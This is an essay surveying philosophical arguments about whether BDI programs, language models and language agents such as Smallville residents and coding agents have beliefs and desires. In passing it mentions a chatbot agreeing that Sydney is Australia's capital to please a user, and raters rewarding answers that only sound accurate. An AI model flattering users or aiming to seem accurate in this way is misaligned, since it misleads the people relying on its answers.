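Some programmers explicitly build beliefs and desires into their programs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe a long tradition of programs based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. Such a program stores beliefs, which represent the world; desires, which are conditions it might bring about; and intentions, which are the desires it has adopted for action. Its intentions must be consistent, although its desires can conflict.

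The program runs through a cycle:

1. It receives information from its sensors.
2. It updates its beliefs so that they don't contradict the new information.
3. It generates desires that suit its beliefs and its current intentions.
4. It keeps those that are consistent and achievable as intentions.
5. It carries out a plan for each intention. In most of these programs, a programmer has written the plans in advance.

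Calling these programs' stores "beliefs" and "desires" does not show that the programs have either. We could write a thermostat in this style, with a belief called *too cold*, a desire called *room OK* and a plan to turn on the heat, and it would do exactly what the metal strip does. We could also rename the stores *A*, *B* and *C* in a more complicated program without changing anything it does. R-Max has no store called "beliefs", but its table of what actions lead to could more reasonably be called beliefs than the thermostat's *too cold*.

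We have to look at how the program uses each store. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded that the lift is broken. If this record affects how it delivers parcels, gets to its charger and directs visitors, the record is belief-like because it has several uses. But if someone wrote a separate plan for each use, the robot is more like the cricket with an inherited program for singing or keeping quiet. It could not use the record for a new goal until a programmer supplied another plan. A program that worked out its own plans from its beliefs would not have this limitation.

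Agiollo and Omicini want to keep the labels for a practical reason. They worry that people who build agents from machine learning increasingly do without such concepts, and that this makes complex systems harder to engineer. McCarthy similarly argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine can help whoever has to repair it.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model

Brooks, whose robots ran directly from sensing to movement, held that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents above a certain level of generality must have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture everything. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a good estimate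 of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent always observes which state it is in.
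- It accepts goals as inputs, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.
- It can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* successive subgoals, or any choice between such goals. On each one, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

If all this is true, an observer can estimate any of the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. When the true probability is *p*, the error is at most:

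√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, if *p* is 0.5 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.03 when *n* is 501.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose a lever produces a pellet on 35 per cent of presses. The agent's goal is to press it 20 times and get either at most *k* pellets or more than *k*, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. When *k* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet (about 58 per cent likely). When *k* is 7, "at most 7" is better (about 60 per cent). An ideal agent therefore switches its bet when *k* reaches 7, and the observer can divide 7 by 20 to get the correct probability, 0.35. The agent can't bet this well unless its choices depend on how often the lever produces a pellet, whatever its internal workings.

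Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. They also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't always tell which state they are in, provided that *δ* is less than a half. Strangely, this means that even an agent that can't tell any states apart must have information about the world to meet the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so once the agent has made the right opening bet, it can succeed as often as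 possible by moving at random. It might even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent *observes*, it would not need to know the underlying world to do as well as possible.

Even in its original form, the theorem shows only that a model is encoded in what the agent would do. Richens and colleagues say it does not show what the agent knows or that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although no single entry would represent how often the lever gives a reward. Dennett might still say that the agent has beliefs about the lever, since we could predict its behaviour very well by treating it as having them. Carruthers would want to find a separate state inside the agent and see that altering it changed the agent's behaviour, as altering the plans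 did in the Sokoban agent.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents with narrower abilities. The model-free agent with two levers can't accept new goals, and nobody has shown that a rat or a bee can handle anything like the range of goals the proof requires.

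## Language models

We know what *E. coli* achieves by swimming up a gradient, but we have trouble finding anything inside it that is about food. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast produces output that seems to be about Paris, quarks and the French Revolution, but it is hard to say what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve by producing it. It might have belief-like states but no desires, which would make it the reverse of Spurrett's animals.

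### How language models and agents work

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the process roughly like this:

1. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers. At first, the list for "cat" carries no information about the words around it.
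2. In each of many layers, the model updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers for "sat" might come to reflect that it was a cat that sat.
3. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for each possible next token.
4. A program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Engineers first train the model on a very large amount of human-written text. They adjust its connection strengths, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the text is Tolstoy's "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". If the model gives "way" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61, and at a probability of 0.8 it falls to about 0.22. In a second phase, people or other AI systems rate the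 model's responses, and engineers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the lists of numbers it computes, differ for every text. If a model has long-standing beliefs, they are presumably in its weights, while anything like a passing thought would be in its activations.

A language agent is a larger program that uses a language model to work on an ongoing task. It keeps records, feeds the relevant ones back into the model, and carries out the actions that the model's output specifies, such as moving a character around a simulated town, searching the web or editing code.

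### A model of a board game

To decide whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are much more confident about the internal states than about the dispositions.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The researchers trained the model only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, and gave it no information about the board or the rules. It learned to produce mostly legal moves.

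To find out how, they trained a second network, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because the activations might carry a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from that.

The researchers therefore altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a square had changed. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. The researchers had also left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games. The model still did well on games that began with that move, so it can't simply have memorised them.

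Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

| Condition on internal states | Evidence that models meet it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| They carry information about the world. | Probes can work out the Othello board from activations. | A probe may do some of the work itself. |
| They affect what the system does. | Altering the activations changes the predicted moves. | Othello-GPT may get from the board to a move by thousands of separate rules. |
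| They take part in something like ordinary reasoning. | Models trained on the output of a hidden process come to track how probable each of its hidden states is. | Models that perform well can still have incoherent internal maps, for example of a city. |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent. | GPT-3, shown which numerical codes go with shades of red, could work out codes for blue. | The same structure could fit several different subjects. |
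| A selection process produced them. | Training keeps changes that reduce prediction errors. | The changes are not random, as mutations are. |

Some of the conditions are easier to meet than others. The methyl groups in *E. coli* also carry information, affect what the cell does, and result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree, and think language models meet them to a higher degree. The evidence about reasoning and structure therefore matters most.

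In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to do addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 5 hours after 9 is 2. At first the model memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new ones too. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add by moving around it. This is good evidence against the idea that such systems can only repeat stored answers, though it doesn't show how often a large model uses a general method like this.

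A different objection is that a model trained only on text can't represent anything outside the text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus has never seen anything on land, so when an islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus doesn't know what the message is about.

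But people also talk about many things they have never seen and couldn't pick out. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that we can refer to Plato because our use of his name goes back through other speakers to him, and they think training on human writing connects a model to Plato in a similar way. The objection also applies less to models that take in images. Davidson would probably still ask whether a text-only model shares enough of a world with us for us to compare its responses with ours.

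Even if Othello-GPT represents the board, that representation isn't belief-like in the sense used here, because the model uses it only to predict legal moves. Larger models provide better evidence that a model can use the same information in several ways. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in 2024. The same features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two stored facts, and could also apply its information about capitals to a different state.

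### Representing a claim and believing it

A model that summarises a pamphlet about the flat earth has to represent the claim that the earth is flat, but this doesn't mean it believes the claim. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for when an internal state represents a claim as true in the way a belief does:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects the model should know about, the state mostly marks true claims as true and false ones as false.
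- **Coherence:** the markings fit together, so that the model doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the markings affect what the model outputs.

Othello-GPT's record of the board meets the accuracy condition, and the experiments that altered this record show that the model uses it. The evidence on coherence is weaker than it looks, because the probe had to put each square in exactly one class and so could not have classified a square as both black and white. The experiments hardly test uniformity, since they deal with only one subject.

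Other researchers have looked for a general marker of truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes generalised badly, for example to statements with "not" added. A probe that detected the model's beliefs should have reversed its output when a statement was negated. The probes may instead have detected something that only correlated with truth in the training examples, such as how familiar a statement is. The models in these experiments are now old, but Goldstein and Levinstein still described the question as unsettled in 2026.

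Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model could settle the question. Suppose researchers find that one part of an image classifier responds most to a pattern of pixels that looks to them like a dog's snout, and conclude that the system recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But it was the researchers who decided that the pattern was a snout. Similarly, if a cluster of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle, this would not show that she was thinking about Argentina.

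This is a good reason not to trust labels based only on what a pattern looks like to us. It is a weaker objection to the Othello experiment, where changing a state had just the effects we would expect if that state represented a disc. Similarly, if stimulating the Argentina-shaped neurons made the woman give directions to Buenos Aires, we would have some reason to connect them with Argentina.

Even a correct list of the concepts active in a model would not be enough to establish what it believes or wants. If *dog*, *man* and *bite* are all active, we still don't know who bit whom, or whether the model takes the event to have happened, fears it or is planning it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should aim for "propositional interpretability", the ability to identify a system's attitudes to whole claims. Ideally, they could keep a running log of what the system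 believes, what it wants and how probable it considers different claims.

Researchers don't have such a log, but they have made some progress towards one. Goldstein and Levinstein mention "activation oracles", language models that other researchers have trained to take in a model's activations and answer ordinary questions about them. The oracles have detected undesirable tendencies that a model acquired in later training. We would still need to check their answers by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

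### When speaking is the only action

Suppose someone insists to a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. What we should conclude about its beliefs depends on what it is trying to do:

| Possible goal | What the output suggests about its beliefs |
|---|---|
| To say what is true | It believes that Sydney is the capital. |
| To please the user | It believes that the user wants agreement, and may believe that the capital is Canberra. |
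| To continue the text plausibly | It believes that agreement is the likeliest continuation, and may have no view about Australia. |

Belief and desire explain behaviour only together, as Bennett argued about animals, so we can't infer a chatbot's beliefs from what it says unless we know its goal. The same is true of people, but we can watch what else they do. Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia but flies to Canberra to visit parliament probably doesn't believe what she said. We have fewer ways to check what a chatbot believes if it only produces text.

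Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that we should be careful about using words like "believes" for language models. If we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, it computes which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. In 2023, Shanahan and his colleagues suggested that we think of the model behind a chatbot as playing a role. It produces what a certain character would say, and the character can change with the conversation.

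In the game of twenty questions, a person who says she has thought of an object keeps it in mind while others try to guess it. A chatbot can also say that it has thought of an object, and answer questions about it consistently. But if the player gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. Apparently it had never settled on one.

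An interpreter would have said that the chatbot believed the object was, say, a mouse, though nothing inside the chatbot distinguished a mouse from other small, soft animals. The example is a good reason to be careful about inferring beliefs from a conversation. But it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about anything, and it is harder to apply to an agent that writes its choice in a private file and checks the file before each answer.

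Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer a lot, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that the model has one lasting goal, perhaps to please the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it.

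The first reply seems more promising. Desires don't have to last long, and if the chess-playing agent keeps choosing moves that help it win, we can predict what it will do next. The second reply is too easily made to fit any result. Bennett would want independent evidence that the model was aiming to please, such as a change in its answers when it received information about what pleased a particular user.

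Some evidence points to more lasting preferences. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and reported that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than those of smaller ones. Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier. The models also only answered questions, so their choices may not show which outcomes they would work to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 made offers in bargaining games. GPT-3 proposed a more generous split after it had played the recipient, while GPT-4's offer didn't change. In their 2026 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein still call for tests of whether such strategies survive changes in the prompt.

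### Libraries and new names

If a chatbot only passes on what people have written, we may not need to look for its goals. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit human knowledge without having any of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are a cultural technology and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

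Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the view that language models are like libraries against the objection that models produce new sentences, while a library contains only what people put there. They argue that if a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it has the right causal connection to what the author wrote. They then imagine a simple program that replaces the names in sentences with other names. If it changes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but still meaningful, because its words and structure both come from human writing.

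A program that picked words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think this would be as meaningless as the same sentence drawn in sand by the wind, because the words would have come together by luck. A language model's output, by contrast, reliably makes sense because its training text did. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the library view can explain how new sentences have meaning without assuming that the model has a mind.

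New names are a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and describe the person's life. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it can't get its reference from human writing as "Shakespeare" does. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, then names and discusses its parts, so that both the names and the things named are new.

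On a standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must *intend* to use it for something. If the model has no intentions, the reference has to come from someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions might explain the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated responses in training | Models that never had this phase also produce text that seems meaningful. |
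| The engineers | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text. |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random generator could produce the same prompt by chance. |
| The reader | Readers might also learn something from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and predicts wet weather, but the croak isn't a word. |

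Lederman and Mahowald consider the fourth the most promising, and don't claim to have shown that it fails. Another option is to deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. A reader could still work out that the description fits Robespierre, much as she might solve a riddle. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option, but they see a drawback in denying that apparently meaningful text has meaning. The argument gives some reason to think that language models have intentions, but probably not a strong one, since it depends on a judgement about an unusual kind of name.

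Anyone who accepts interpretationism has a more direct reason to attribute beliefs to language models. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a good explanation in terms of beliefs should make accurate predictions, apply in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It may then say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. In principle, we could explain this by the model's weights, but nobody could work through the calculation by hand. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can also predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

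Language models have a much better claim than thermostats to beliefs of the kind that Dennett described with his intentional stance. A one-line description of a thermostat's switch predicts its behaviour just as well as attributing beliefs to it does, but nobody can work out which token a language model will produce from the description "it predicts the next token". Lederman and Mahowald stress that having such beliefs may not amount to much, since on many views rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs too. They also accept that interpretationists would have to say that a model believed nothing if it contradicted itself in answer to every question.

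### Cappelen and Dever's argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever make the boldest case. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. From these they infer other mental states step by step:

1. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it.
2. Anything that knows things believes them.
3. Answering a question is an action.
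4. Anything that acts has intentions, and therefore goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They treat its answering questions as strong evidence for this, not as what makes it a cognitive agent. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. Similarly, imaginary cases in which something answers questions without understanding them don't show that ChatGPT is such a case.

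They also reply to several common objections. Some people say that a language model is just autocomplete. But a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed cotton and linen, and it doesn't follow that it is just that and has no value. Others point to the strange mistakes that models make. But children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and we don't conclude that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans don't think just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

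Another objection is that nothing in a model's training could give it goals of its own. Cappelen and Dever compare training with natural selection, because training keeps weights that do well and changes those that do badly. They think this can give ChatGPT the aim of telling the truth, since the model learned from text by people who were mostly trying to tell the truth.

The replies about autocomplete and mistakes are convincing, but the argument from observation is weaker than the comparison with Jones suggests. Jones's knife is good evidence of guilt because innocent people rarely stand over corpses with knives. Similarly, human answers are good evidence of understanding because people who don't understand a question rarely answer it well. We can't assume the same of a system trained to produce the kind of text that people who understand things write. It may well understand, but we need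 to know more about how it produces its answers.

The claim about truth is also doubtful. A model trained on human writing learns to continue novels, advertisements and conspiracy theories as well as encyclopedias. Before the second phase of training, the aim that best fits this behavior is to match the text, whether or not it is true. Rewarding accurate answers could give the model the more specific aim of telling the truth, but raters may also reward answers that only sound accurate.

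### Agents with memories and plans

Language agents give us more to go on, because they do things other than answer questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that uses a language model and starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It then goes through a cycle:

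1. It records what happens around it as sentences in a long file of memories.
2. It uses the language model to rate how important and relevant these memories are.
3. It uses the model to draw general conclusions about itself and the other residents, and stores these too.
4. It makes a plan for the day and revises it when something unexpected happens.

One resident had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what various theories of belief and desire imply about such an agent:

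| Theory | What belief and desire require | Does the agent have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act | The agent tends to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. | Yes. |
| Interpretationism | Beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour. | Yes, because the party explains why it had all those conversations. |
| Fodor's view | Internal states have meaning, cause behaviour, and mostly work as common sense says beliefs and desires do. | Yes, because stored sentences do all this. |
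| Dispositions that include experiences | The agent also tends to have certain conscious experiences. | At most a borderline case, if it isn't conscious. |
| Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure | The agent tends to feel pleasure when it seems to get what it wants. | It has no desires if it isn't conscious. |
| Roles taken from human psychology | States play the roles that scientists discover in people. | Possibly not, since the agent works so differently. |

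They think the case is especially clear on Fodor's view, since the agent's language of thought is English. But calling something a desire doesn't make it one, as with the programs that have labelled stores. We therefore need to see what the agent does with a sentence such as "You desire to hold a party".

An agent in Smallville seems able to use the information that a neighbour likes music for different goals, such as planning a party, choosing her a present or avoiding her when it wants quiet. It would not need a separate routine for each, because the language model can work out a plan for a new goal. An experimenter could also replace the party with another goal without changing the agent's memories. If the agent then used the same memories to pursue the new goal, it would have belief-like and desire-like states as defined here. The model-based agent with two levers works similarly, but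 Smallville's agents store their information in sentences.

Butlin holds that a desire must do more than represent a goal. This is surely right, since a novel can represent a character's goals without wanting anything. In Smallville, though, an agent's stated goals also influence which new observations it attends to, what it plans and what it does. Butlin could reasonably ask for more, for example that the agent acquire its goals by learning what is good or bad for it.

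Shanahan could say that the language model is only predicting what a person who wanted to hold a party would do, so the desire belongs to a fictional character. This would be a good objection if the character existed only in a story, but the sentence about the party determines what the program does in its simulated town, and would still do so if the town were real. Someone who defines desire by its role can accept that the model got its ability to plan from imitating people.

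Smallville's language model is now several generations old, and newer agents work on harder tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein's preprint (2024) relied mostly on bargaining games and briefly mentioned a robot arm. The published version, which has the same title, adds a passage on agents that write software. A coding agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, change code in many files, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes there is an error in a certain file and wants the program to meet the user's requirements.

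This behaviour also allows better tests than a conversation does. When the code fails a test, the agent has to revise its record of what the code does. If the user changes the requirements halfway through, the agent can use what it has already learned about the code for a different purpose. An agent that does both is using information much as the scrub jays used their memories of hidden food.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution:

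- The user sets the agent's goals.
- Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.
- The agent's behaviour depends on its original training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

The first reason doesn't seem very important, because where a desire came from doesn't determine whether it is a desire. An engineer may want to fix a program only because her manager asked her to, and a laboratory rat is hungry because someone withheld its food. The second reason concerns how long beliefs last, so it doesn't apply to agents that keep their files, as Smallville's residents did.

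The third objection is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argued in 2025 that current training methods give models shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt, rather than an ability to weigh conflicting norms. People also have conflicting desires, so conflict alone doesn't show that an agent lacks them. But if small changes of wording decide which instruction the agent follows, it is hard to say what the agent wants. We could test this by rewording its instructions without changing their meaning or the agent's information, and checking whether it still works towards the same result.

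In both 2024 and 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions that beliefs and desires require. For a coding agent in the middle of a task, the evidence for beliefs and desires, at least as defined here, seems fairly good. The evidence is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions, because we often can't tell which goal its answers serve.

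Lyon and van Duijn and colleagues would say that even the coding agent isn't cognitive, because it isn't alive. If they are right and the agent has belief-like and desire-like states, having such states isn't enough for cognition either. Someone who finds that hard to accept could drop the requirement of life, but would then need another reason to exclude the thermostat. The obvious reason is that the thermostat, unlike the agent, can't use the same information for many different goals.
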